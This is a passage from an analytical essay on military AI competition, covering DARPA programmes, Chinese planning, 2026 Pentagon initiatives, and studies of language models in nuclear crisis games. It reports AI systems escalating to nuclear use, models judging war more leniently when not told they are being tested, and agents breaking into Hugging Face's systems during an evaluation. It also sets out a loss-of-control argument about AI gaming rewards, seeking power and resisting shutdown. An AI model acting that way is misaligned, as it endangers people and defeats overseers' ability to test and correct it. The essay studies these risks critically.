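Two men with different aims shaped the programme. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to build up American computer research broadly and see what became possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would pay only for specific military products with deadlines. Cooper got his way on how the programme was presented, but the budget was closer to Kahn's priorities. The May 1983 draft gave military applications $130.5 million of the $689 million planned for the first phase, or 19 per cent. Universities were to get 25 to 30 per cent of the funding, and most of the rest would go to industry.

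So the people who wrote the promises needed them to be large, and the people who would do the work had no reason to object. But some outsiders objected. In 1984 the computer scientist Severo Ornstein and his co-authors, whom Salisbury quotes, saw in the plan "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism, and a common if regrettable tendency to exaggerate". When the goals became unreachable, DARPA stopped talking about them. Salisbury found that no annual report or testimony to Congress mentioned the programme after 1988, although its budget heading continued to receive money. Congress never demanded that DARPA account for the programme's results.

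DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, withdrew its support before they had finished, and never gave them complete access to its records. They still conclude that the agency probably spent the money as well as any government research programme does, and better than most. The programme trained researchers, and MOSIS, a service DARPA had started earlier, let university scientists have their own chip designs made. These were real benefits, but they were not what Congress had funded the programme to produce.

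### Rules, assistants and three waves

Fear of Japan also helped start the best-known attempt to write down common sense. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, the American consortium. His staff entered everyday facts by hand, such as that people stay dead once they die. The companies behind MCC paid at first, and defence agencies later supported the work, partly through a DARPA programme of the late 1990s on large knowledge bases for analysing international crises. It is hard to tell how much of the total cost the defence agencies covered. After more than three decades Cyc held millions of statements, but it never became the general store of common sense that other programs could draw on. When DARPA called for bids on common sense in 2018, it sought different methods.

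DARPA's next large attempt was an office assistant that would learn. Its Personalized Assistant that Learns programme started in 2003, with first awards of about $22 million to the research institute SRI International and $7 million to Carnegie Mellon. Press accounts put the eventual total near $150 million. The stated reason was that officers were overloaded with messages, meetings and reports. SRI's assistant, CALO, was supposed to learn its user's habits without reprogramming. The evaluators compared versions with and without what it had learned.

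Some of the software went into the Army's command-post system. The most famous result, Siri, was unplanned. It began as the product of a company that SRI spun off in 2007 and Apple bought in 2010. Siri was a great success for the public, and it supports the idea that defence research produces unexpected benefits. It is much weaker evidence about lifelong learning, because early Siri learned very little from its users.

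By 2017 DARPA had fitted this history into three waves of AI. In the first, people wrote rules, as in expert systems and Cyc. In the second, machines learned statistical patterns from large amounts of data. In the third, which was still to come, machines would understand context, explain themselves and adapt to new situations from few examples. Common sense and lifelong learning belong to the third wave.

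In September 2018 DARPA announced the AI Next campaign, with more than $2 billion over several years. The agency's reason was that machines could not reason about context, and nobody could train them in advance for every situation. The sum covered existing programmes as well as new ones, such as the $70 million Machine Common Sense programme.

The three waves accurately describe the weaknesses of AI in 2017, but they were a poor forecast of what would fix them. The large gains in everyday reasoning came from companies that extended the second wave by training general models on far more data. The account has held up better on lifelong learning, since a deployed model in 2026 still depends on engineers, or on its notes, to improve. An agency that funds speculative research also has an obvious interest in the view that current technology is about to reach its limits.

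### China and the security dilemma

A security dilemma can arise between two states that both want only to be safe. The first state builds a weapon to protect itself. Because the weapon would also help in an attack, the second state cannot tell whether it is meant for protection, and builds one too. The first state takes this as a sign of hostility, and both have spent more without becoming safer.

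Software that recognises trucks under camouflage helps a defender stop an invasion, but it also helps an invader destroy the defender's supplies. Rivals also can't inspect it. A satellite can count drones on an airfield, but it can't show whether their software would ignore a plywood truck, or how quickly the owner could train it to recognise a new decoy. DARPA's 1983 plan sends mixed signals. It promises defences against massed forces that would make a major war less likely, but it also describes autonomous vehicles on "far-ranging reconnaissance and attack missions", which a Soviet reader would have noticed.

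China's State Council published its plan for a new generation of AI in July 2017. The plan aimed for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It sets a target market size of 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) for the core AI industry by 2030, but gives no total for military spending. It cites economic growth, social management and national security as its reasons, and calls for military and civilian researchers to share their work.

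Chinese military writers studied the American "Third Offset" strategy of 2014, which relied on autonomy and AI to preserve the country's military lead. They developed the idea of "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used in every part of a campaign, from reconnaissance to command. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. American officials then cited Chinese ambitions as a reason to hurry.

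This sequence fits the security dilemma, but it would also fit a conflict between two governments that simply want incompatible things. If China means to take Taiwan by force and the United States means to prevent it, each is right to fear the other's weapons, and better information would not end the contest. The civilian part of the plan also has an economic motive that would exist without any American threat. The security dilemma is probably one cause of the competition, but not the only one.

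Procurement notices reduce the uncertainty a little. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a study of about 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. They identified 343 contracts for AI equipment and estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on it. The purchases were mostly for intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for unmanned vehicles. Most of the suppliers were young private companies. By 2025, notices had begun to mention open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

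These notices show that the interest is serious and fairly practical. They leave out secret purchases, and a contract doesn't prove that the product works. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so even its own generals don't know how well its intelligentized forces would fight. The evidence of civilian progress is stronger, since Chinese open-weight models now trail the best American ones by months. An American planner can see China as a dangerous rival or an untested one, and the argument from uncertainty gives him reason to assume it is dangerous.

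### From funding research to buying models

For most of this history the Pentagon paid scientists to invent abilities that nobody was selling. In 2026 its emphasis moved to fielding what companies had already built. In a memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January, the Department of War (2026) calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". The unclassified text mentions adversaries but includes neither their names nor evidence about what any of them has. A classified annex may include these details.

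The memo says that the department must "weaponize learning speed". This refers to learning by the organisation and has little to do with lifelong learning in a machine. The memo calls for the department to measure how quickly it completes a cycle of changes and how widely it adopts new tools. The models are to improve by being replaced with newer ones. Suppliers must make it possible to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release, and this will be a main criterion in future purchases.

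Fielding new models within thirty days is a sensible target, since faster fielding helps even when rivals soon copy the model. It may be feasible for a chatbot on an office network. A drone also needs a computer that can run the model, trained crews and its own tests, which would have to be repeated for each month's new model.

Seven projects are to set the pace, with the first demonstrations due within six months:

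- Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting.
- Agent Network builds AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.
- Ender's Foundry speeds up simulation.
- Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years.
- Project Grant applies AI to deterrence.
- GenAI.mil gives staff access to commercial models.
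- Enterprise Agents develops a method for introducing AI agents into office work.

As the memo describes them, all seven are meant to find uses for what commercial models can already do, and none is meant to give machines common sense or the ability to learn while in use.

GenAI.mil is the largest by reach. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* says that the platform opened to the department's 3 million personnel the month before the memo. That figure counts the people who may use the platform and doesn't measure how many do or whether their work improves.

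The memo's incentives will make such questions harder to answer. It calls for measures of both use and effect on missions, and under the memo these will be the main basis for deciding which AI projects get further resources. Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI and autonomy face a funding review, so a commander who tries an AI tool and finds it useless has a financial reason to keep using it. Any unit that wants to protect its exercise budget now has an interest in optimistic reports, whereas in the 1980s that interest was mostly limited to researchers and their sponsors.

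Congress has pushed in the same direction. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that the House and Senate committee versions of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 both required the department to integrate commercial AI and set up rules for governing the models.

### A command for autonomous weapons

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would build and supply drones and robots for all the services. The United States has 11 combatant commands and last added one in 2019. The reason for the new command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, is that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing have made precise strikes affordable for almost anyone, and the Pentagon increasingly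 doubts that it can keep relying on very expensive weapons. The article attributes about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine to drones. Ukraine turned to drones because it was short of armour and aircraft, and drones also keep pilots out of danger.

The hope of replacing scarce soldiers is explicit here. Hegseth named the planning team Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which an English army with longbows defeated a larger French one. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, points out that he did not mention who won the war. France won it around 1453, so the name illustrates a tactical advantage better than a strategic one.

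Replacing soldiers at the front with machines creates a need for people elsewhere. The command had until 4 December, one of its first deadlines, to tell the services how to set up careers in robotics, and the Army already has a specialty for warrant officers who will teach soldiers to use robots. The command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its planners meant to discuss its legal powers with Congress by the end of December 2026 and to choose a commander by 7 January. According to their memo, the secretary can delegate powers he already has if no legislation passes.

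Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that the command's start-up funds depend on a reconciliation bill whose passage is in doubt. Reconciliation bills are budget bills that the Senate can pass by simple majority.

For the drones themselves the sums are enormous. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) gives the department's request for fiscal 2027 under the heading Drone Dominance:

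| Purpose | Request, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defending against enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Autonomy that lets systems work together | 4.5 |
| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 |
| Total | 53.6 |

Hegseth has also asked for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation, which he describes as a one-time investment. It is unclear how much the two requests overlap, so they can't simply be added together. Congress had not approved either when he spoke in October.

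The table also shows how the two abilities rank as spending priorities. DARPA's whole Machine Common Sense programme cost about 0.4 per cent of what the Pentagon wants to spend on buying unmanned systems in one year. The Army plans to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or at most about $2,900 each. A drone at that price cannot carry the computer that today's best common-sense models need. For now the department is buying drones in large numbers and expects the software to improve later.

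### Whether defence money still shapes the technology

In the 1960s the Pentagon was the largest funder of advanced computer science in the United States, and in 1983 a DARPA office director could plausibly hope to advance a whole field. The Pentagon no longer has that much influence over general AI. The department wants to draw on private investment, which the January memo puts at "hundreds of billions" of dollars. By comparison, $2 billion over several years is small, and the improvement in everyday reasoning since 2018 would very probably have happened without it.

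Defence money still influences the terms on which companies supply their models. The memo orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, the same demand that led to the break with Anthropic. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, advice to contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that this language conflicts with common commercial safety limits and suggests that firms may need separate products for the government. A company that wants these contracts has a reason to build a model with fewer restrictions. This affects which requests a model refuses more than what it is able to do.

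Defence funding can also determine whether anyone works on a problem that has no civilian market. Companies want models that learn on the job, but few of their customers need one that learns on a small computer, without a network, from a handful of examples that an enemy may have staged. DARPA's lifelong learning programme addressed part of this problem but left most of it unsolved. Funders other than the Pentagon seem unlikely to pay for the rest.

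The 1983 plan gives some guidance on what such a programme could promise. It was right about the direction, since machines now understand speech, interpret scenes and drive themselves on some roads. But it was wrong about the dates by decades, and wrong to rely on hand-written rules. That is a respectable result for research in general, but a government that funds research in order to be first needs the dates to be right.

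## The risks that racing adds

Military AI would cause some accidents, and could help start or worsen a war, even if every government moved at a careful pace. The case against racing therefore depends on how much these risks increase when governments hurry to get ahead of a rival.

Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" in a race to superintelligence: a rival might win, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of AI. The first is a reason to doubt that racing is worthwhile, while the other two are harms that the race itself could cause. The most immediate danger of haste is ordinary accidents, which aren't on the list and don't require superintelligence.

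### Accidents

Suppose a drone's software begins with 20 serious faults, and each week of testing finds a tenth of those that remain. After w weeks, the number left is

20 × 0.9ʷ,

which is 5.6 after twelve weeks and 13.1 after four. The careful programme still fields a flawed drone, and cutting the tests to four weeks adds 7.5 more faults.

The numbers are invented, and the model overstates what testing can do, because weeks of trials on a summer range won't reveal a fault that appears only in snow. Testers have to seek out unusual conditions or wait for them. A programme short of time will probably drop those trials first, since they are slow and expensive. The remaining faults will then mostly be ones that appear when conditions change.

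Haste also gives crews less time to learn what a system does badly. If a system gives wrong advice one time in 20, a crew that watches it ten times has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no mistake, and may conclude that the system is reliable. Watching it 50 times reduces that chance to 8 per cent. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models could make crews start learning again with each version.

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's advice, and algorithm aversion is unjustified rejection of it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Each person tried to identify a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. Training may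 be the reason, though the researchers say they can't prove it. The cadets were also volunteers answering a 12-minute survey, in conditions very different from a night shift with hundreds of targets to approve.

Two other findings that Kahn and colleagues cite are less reassuring. In earlier research, people made more errors from over-relying on a machine when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. With Maven's help, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. The reduction in staff is impressive, but it leaves about a hundredth as many people to notice a mistake.

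Defenders of haste can reply that people also die because of delay and distrust. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A base under drone attack may also lose people every week that a working interceptor waits for approval. In the fault model, the first week of testing removes two faults and the twelfth removes only 0.6, so a commander at war might sensibly skip the twelfth week, but hardly ever the first. The reply is much weaker for a state at peace, where nobody is dying for lack of the system. Armed forces also have their own reasons to be cautious because, as Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge, they prefer reliable and predictable weapons.

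Common sense would lower the risk of accidents at any given pace, but a government in a race may use the improvement as a reason to test less. If common sense halves the drone's original faults to ten, four weeks of testing leaves 6.6, more than would remain after twelve weeks of testing without common sense. Lifelong learning would help prevent repeats of the same kind of accident. But it would also change the system after the crew had learned to trust it, and a weapon whose weights keep changing is hard to test.

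### How a race could lead to war

AI would speed up fighting even if nobody raced. According to Kempkey and colleagues, Cold War leaders had hours to decide and could talk to each other directly, and still sometimes only just contained a crisis. A race adds pressure to hand decisions to machines before anyone knows how the machines behave. Several governments have promised to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch, and a weaker state that is losing ground may find automation attractive.

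Doubt about the balance of power is another route to war. In a standard model of bargaining, which James Fearon set out in 1995, two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them, and a war would cost each 10. If both put their own chance of winning at 50 per cent, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Any split that gives both at least 40 is better than war. But if each puts its own chance at 65 per cent, each expects 55, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. Let p_A and p_B be the two states' estimates of their own chances, and c_A and c_B the costs of war as shares of the territory's value. A peaceful split exists only if

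p_A + p_B ≤ 1 + c_A + c_B.

AI could raise the left side, since rivals can't inspect each other's software. Rendall and colleagues add that measurements of AI's abilities are imprecise, and that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already hacked its systems. A race makes all this worse if it brings more secrecy and faster change, because each side's information about the other goes out of date sooner.

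A state may also fight because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of winning today but only a 30 per cent chance next year. War today is worth 50 to it, but next year the rival will need to offer only 20 to avoid war, and the rival cannot bind itself now to offer more. If most of the territory's value lies in the future, the state does better by attacking now.

The best reply to these arguments is that nuclear weapons make war far more damaging. If war does damage of 60 to each side instead of 10, both can prefer a peaceful split even when each is certain of winning, and the declining state expects to gain nothing by attacking. Rendall and colleagues accept much of this and find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction,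 and an attack on data centres might not end a rival's programme.

They add, however, that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do the same if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would raise the stakes in an existing dispute. Even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make leaders quick to launch in a crisis.

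A great-power war could also grow out of a smaller one. Kempkey and colleagues model this risk as the product of four factors: the rate of smaller wars, the share that draw in great powers on opposing sides, the share of those that come under pressure to escalate, and the share of those in which de-escalation fails. Because the factors multiply, the risk would be about 3.4 times as high if AI raised each of the last three by half. They claim to know only the likely direction of these changes, not their size, and they consider it possible that AI will also improve crisis management. There were already 61 conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

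### Language models in crisis games

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tried to observe AI's effect on escalation directly by having language models lead invented nations that could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all the models escalated early on. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most models had rare outbursts of violent or nuclear escalation.

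Those models are now old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. He ran 21 games, six between each pair of models and one in which each model played a copy of itself. A turn had four steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It forecast the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and separately chose an action. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement, so models could bluff.
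4. Both actions took effect at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and only that model knew that the escalation was unintended.

The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached each level at least once.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Strategic nuclear war |
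|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a less extreme choice. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

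In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and never beat another model. In games with one, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. Payne's deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully isolate their effect, but *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 320 games between models. War broke out in 65 per cent of the basic games and in every game that the players knew would last exactly ten rounds. When the players could communicate, the figure fell to 42.5 per cent.

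A known end to a rivalry encourages aggression because restraint can't be rewarded later. Racing can create such a deadline. A government that expects its rival to be out of reach by 2028 has less to gain from patience in 2027.

### What the games can show

Nuclear use looked almost routine in Payne's games but was rare in a larger test. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and actual use in less than 2 per cent.

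GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so a difference between models can't explain the whole gap. Part of it is arithmetic. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use a weapon at least once in

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28 per cent

of games, compared with GPT-5.2's actual 64. The rest probably comes from the design. Payne's models had territory to lose and opponents who struck back, and one of the two leaders they played had a taste for risk written into the role.

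The answers also depend on details that should matter less, such as whether the models are told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war under 32 combinations of conditions. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when he added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Without that sentence, the probability of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12. Chupilkin doesn't take this as proof of deception, but a reassuring score in a safety test may not predict how a model will behave in actual use.

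*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) also tests the effect of language, using a game with a fixed history in which only the language of the prompt changes. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that in a simulated dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the prompt encouraged coercion, while a prompt about norms strongly reduced escalation.

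Comparisons between models and people have given mixed results. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four crisis simulations. The models' choices were close to the human ones at first and diverged later, and their explanations stressed stability and cooperation. So the games don't show that AI is more warlike than people in general, let alone how a president would act with real cities at stake.

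Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but an AI adviser can still influence which options reach those people. Jensen and colleagues ran each escalation question five times and found that all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two staff officers could therefore ask the same model the same question and bring their commander opposite advice. A staff with time can repeat the question and notice the disagreement, but one racing to decide first may ask only once.

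### Whether better AI would reduce misjudgement

Leaders misjudge rivals when they are tired, frightened or badly informed, and AI might be less prone to some of these failings. Rendall and colleagues add that it could help monitor arms control agreements and let states make binding commitments, which would address the declining state's problem in the bargaining model. This is the best argument that military AI could make war less likely, and the games give it some support, since Payne's models mostly forecast their opponents' moves fairly well.

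The forecasts failed when they mattered most. In one game, GPT-5.2 had acted with restraint for most of 18 turns. On the next turn, Gemini cited that record and forecast a large conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had learned what to expect from behavior that GPT-5.2 controlled.

Lifelong learning would make this kind of error more likely, since systems that learn quickly are easier to mislead. It would help more with slow, repetitive work, such as learning which troop movements are part of a yearly exercise. It would also make the balance of power harder to judge, since an estimate of a rival's system could be wrong a week later.

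Common sense in AI should reduce the risk of war if it includes an understanding of what people want and fear. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI short of superintelligence may overlook things that people grasp intuitively. They cite Payne's earlier argument that, in the Cuban missile crisis, a machine programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes that the officials avoided. But leaders would also be more willing to rely on a machine with good common sense, and people would have less time to object. The net effect depends on whether governments use the machine to check their judgement or to save time, and a race encourages them to save time.

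Better AI would also have to reduce both sides' false optimism at once. It could give each government a more accurate count of the other's tanks while leaving each uncertain about the other's AI, which it cannot inspect. Sharing information about AI would reduce that uncertainty, but states that are racing have reason to keep that information secret.

### Loss of control

Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the gravest of the dangers, because it could threaten human survival. Their argument has five steps:

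1. Developers can't state exactly what they want from an AI system. They train it with rewards that stand in for their wishes, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the rewards.
2. Good behaviour in training doesn't reveal why the system behaves well. Many different goals could produce the same behaviour there and different behaviour in use.
3. More power, more resources and a better chance of survival help with almost any goal. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would therefore be likely to seek them, and could harm people as a by-product, without any hostility.
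4. People probably couldn't switch it off, because it could copy itself over the internet or persuade them to leave it running.
5. A race makes it more likely that somebody builds such a system before anyone knows how to give it the right goals.

A careful developer could also fail at the first four steps, so only the fifth counts against racing. Racing leaves less time and money for safety research. It makes the United States and China less likely to cooperate on that research, and it encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate. A government that considers defeat unbearable may also accept a high chance of disaster to avoid being defeated.

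The risk also grows with the number of competitors. Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that its system is safe. If ten developers judge independently, the chance that at least one wrongly launches is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious actor decides for everyone. A single state could also reduce the risk for everyone by solving the safety problem and sharing the solution. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

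The evidence is strongest for the early steps. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR, a group that tests AI models, investigated and found that about 700 agents took part. The attack supports the claim that AI systems break rules to complete a task, but it is much weaker evidence that a future system would try to take power. Researchers disagree about whether one would. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40 per cent put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 per cent or more.

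Fearon's complaint that nobody can reason usefully about an AI with unlimited powers applies here too. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat that is hard to conceive of, as viruses once were, isn't necessarily improbable, but this doesn't help us estimate the threat's size.

Aschenbrenner offers a more practical objection, that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety. A careful leader might be safer than a careless one, but the plan works only if the leader actually stops to do that work, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the present US administration would. If China trails by months, as its open-weight models suggest, the US could stop for only months before China caught up, and nobody knows whether that would be enough time.

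For today's military systems, the danger is less dramatic. A government at war may field AI that it cannot properly control and give it too much authority. Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of the risks they study. It depends on whether safety measures greatly reduce speed or performance. If the reduction is small, an army has little reason to leave them out.

Common sense would help with the simplest failures of control, because a system that understands what people mean is less likely to carry out an order in an absurdly literal way. But Rendall and colleagues point out that an AI could recognise what its designers wanted and still follow the objective they gave it. A better understanding of people would also help a badly aligned system to deceive them and to tell when they were testing it.

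Lifelong learning would probably raise the risk, because the system could change after its evaluation and lose some of its safety training, as in the experiments that Hou and colleagues cite. But quick learning would let people correct a fault sooner, provided they noticed it and the system still accepted correction. Storing what the system learns in written notes, which people can inspect, would be safer than changing its weights. But if changing the weights works better in battle, a government in a race will be tempted to do that instead.

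## The case for racing, premise by premise

A government could accept that racing adds all these risks and still decide to race, if it thought that falling behind would be worse. The argument for doing so needs five premises:

1. The first state to get the technology gains a large and lasting advantage.
2. Rivals will pursue it whatever we do.
3. Haste makes us likelier to be first.
4. Coming second is worse than the risk that haste adds.
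5. Nothing else would work.

"We" could be any government, but in most of the literature it is the United States, and the rival is China. Advocates have two prizes in mind, better weapons (such as drones that have common sense and keep learning in the field) and superintelligence. All five premises have to hold for the same prize, so evidence that armies need better drones does not support a race to superintelligence.

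### Whether the first state gains a large and lasting advantage

This premise is at best half true for weapons. A lead may be large, but models spread within months, and a state keeps its edge only while it adapts faster than its enemies. Advocates of racing have a better case with superintelligence, because they expect AI to take over AI research and turn a small lead into a permanent one. In 2024 Dario Amodei hoped democracies could achieve an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the dominance the United States had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

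Amadori and colleagues quote a bolder forecast from an Anthropic investor pitch, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Open-weight models now trail the best of those models by months. The forecast also covered later generations, so it could still come true, but the measured gaps don't yet support it. Even Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, a leading critic of talk about a race, finds it plausible that AI will one day let the leader make its advantage permanent.

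*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a smaller advantage called "subnuclear dominance". A state that had it could subdue its rivals, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure, but couldn't stop a nuclear attack. This is the most believable form of the premise, because the leader doesn't have to find every nuclear-armed submarine. But a nuclear-armed rival could still threaten to escalate, and it would have a strong reason to copy the weapon.

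### Whether rivals would pursue it anyway

The premise is strong for weapons. The Chinese military already buys AI for target recognition and unmanned vehicles, and Russia and Ukraine are using similar systems against each other. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that armed forces want exactly the abilities that a pause would forbid, such as hacking and autonomous operation. Advocates of racing also have a good historical example in biological weapons. President Nixon gave up the American ones in 1969, but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly expanded its own programme.

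But China may not be racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public words or conduct to suggest it is trying to get there first. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race was constructed and promoted almost entirely by US-associated actors. Some of those actors probably believe it, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they lobby and profit from policies that favour speed.

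Some evidence points the other way. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the established companies that now aim for superintelligence. NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about the idea. A company's ambition is weak evidence of a state programme, though Beijing could quickly adopt the same goal.

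China's conduct is also hard to interpret because the country cannot freely buy the best chips. A government that didn't want superintelligence might look much the same from outside as one that wanted it but lacked the chips. American policy has been inconsistent too. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government intent on winning a race would hardly do.

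The words "whatever we do" make the premise much harder to establish. Evidence that China is working on AI doesn't show that it would work equally hard if the United States slowed down. The Manhattan Project shows how such a mistake can happen. American scientists began it because they feared a German bomb, and by late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was not close to having one. The project continued anyway, and the Soviet Union, which had been spying on it, built its own bomb. Rendall and colleagues fear that China, which may not be racing now, could similarly feel compelled to start if it came to believe the American story.

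Some writers therefore object to the word "race" itself. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could encourage governments to cut corners and discourage them from cooperating, even if no race existed. Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, in which rivals increase their arsenals unusually fast in response to each other. He still thought competition could lead states to neglect safety.

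Scharre's point about spending looks weaker after the Pentagon's latest budget request for drones, though much of that money would pay for airframes and interceptors rather than AI. The word "race" is also misleading because a race has a finish line. Superintelligence might be one, but the contest between painted trucks and retrained drones has none. An army that exhausts its engineers and its crews' trust to get ahead will still have to respond to the enemy's next countermeasure.

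### Whether haste makes a state likelier to be first

The claim seems almost true by definition, since a runner who speeds up is more likely to win. *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in March 2026, reports a debate between two teams of students. The team defending the administration's policy argued that fewer rules and a strong private sector would let the United States outpace China, as it had outproduced the Soviet Union. It preferred an imperfect strategy now to a perfect one later. The opposing team replied that electricity and computing might not grow as fast as the plan required, and that a lead in technology doesn't automatically bring military advantage.

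Rushing can also delay a programme. Suppose a drone programme saves three months by cutting its tests, but has a 30 per cent chance of an accident that grounds the fleet for a year. The expected delay from accidents is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 months, more than the programme saved. These figures are invented, and an accident rate below 25 per cent would reverse the result. Still, cutting paperwork that nobody reads is a better way to save time than cutting trials, because it doesn't raise the risk of an accident.

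Copying is a more general problem, since a leader that hurries also gives its imitators a better model sooner. Spying can reduce the leader's advantage further. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, an unpatched flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. Stealing a model's weights would help a rival even more.

Better security would reduce the theft, but it slows the work. Katzke and Futerman mention air-gapping (cutting a project's computers off from outside networks) and close surveillance of staff. Both cost money and might put off talented researchers. Putting the whole project in one guarded place also gives an enemy a single target. The Manhattan Project leaked to Moscow despite wartime secrecy.

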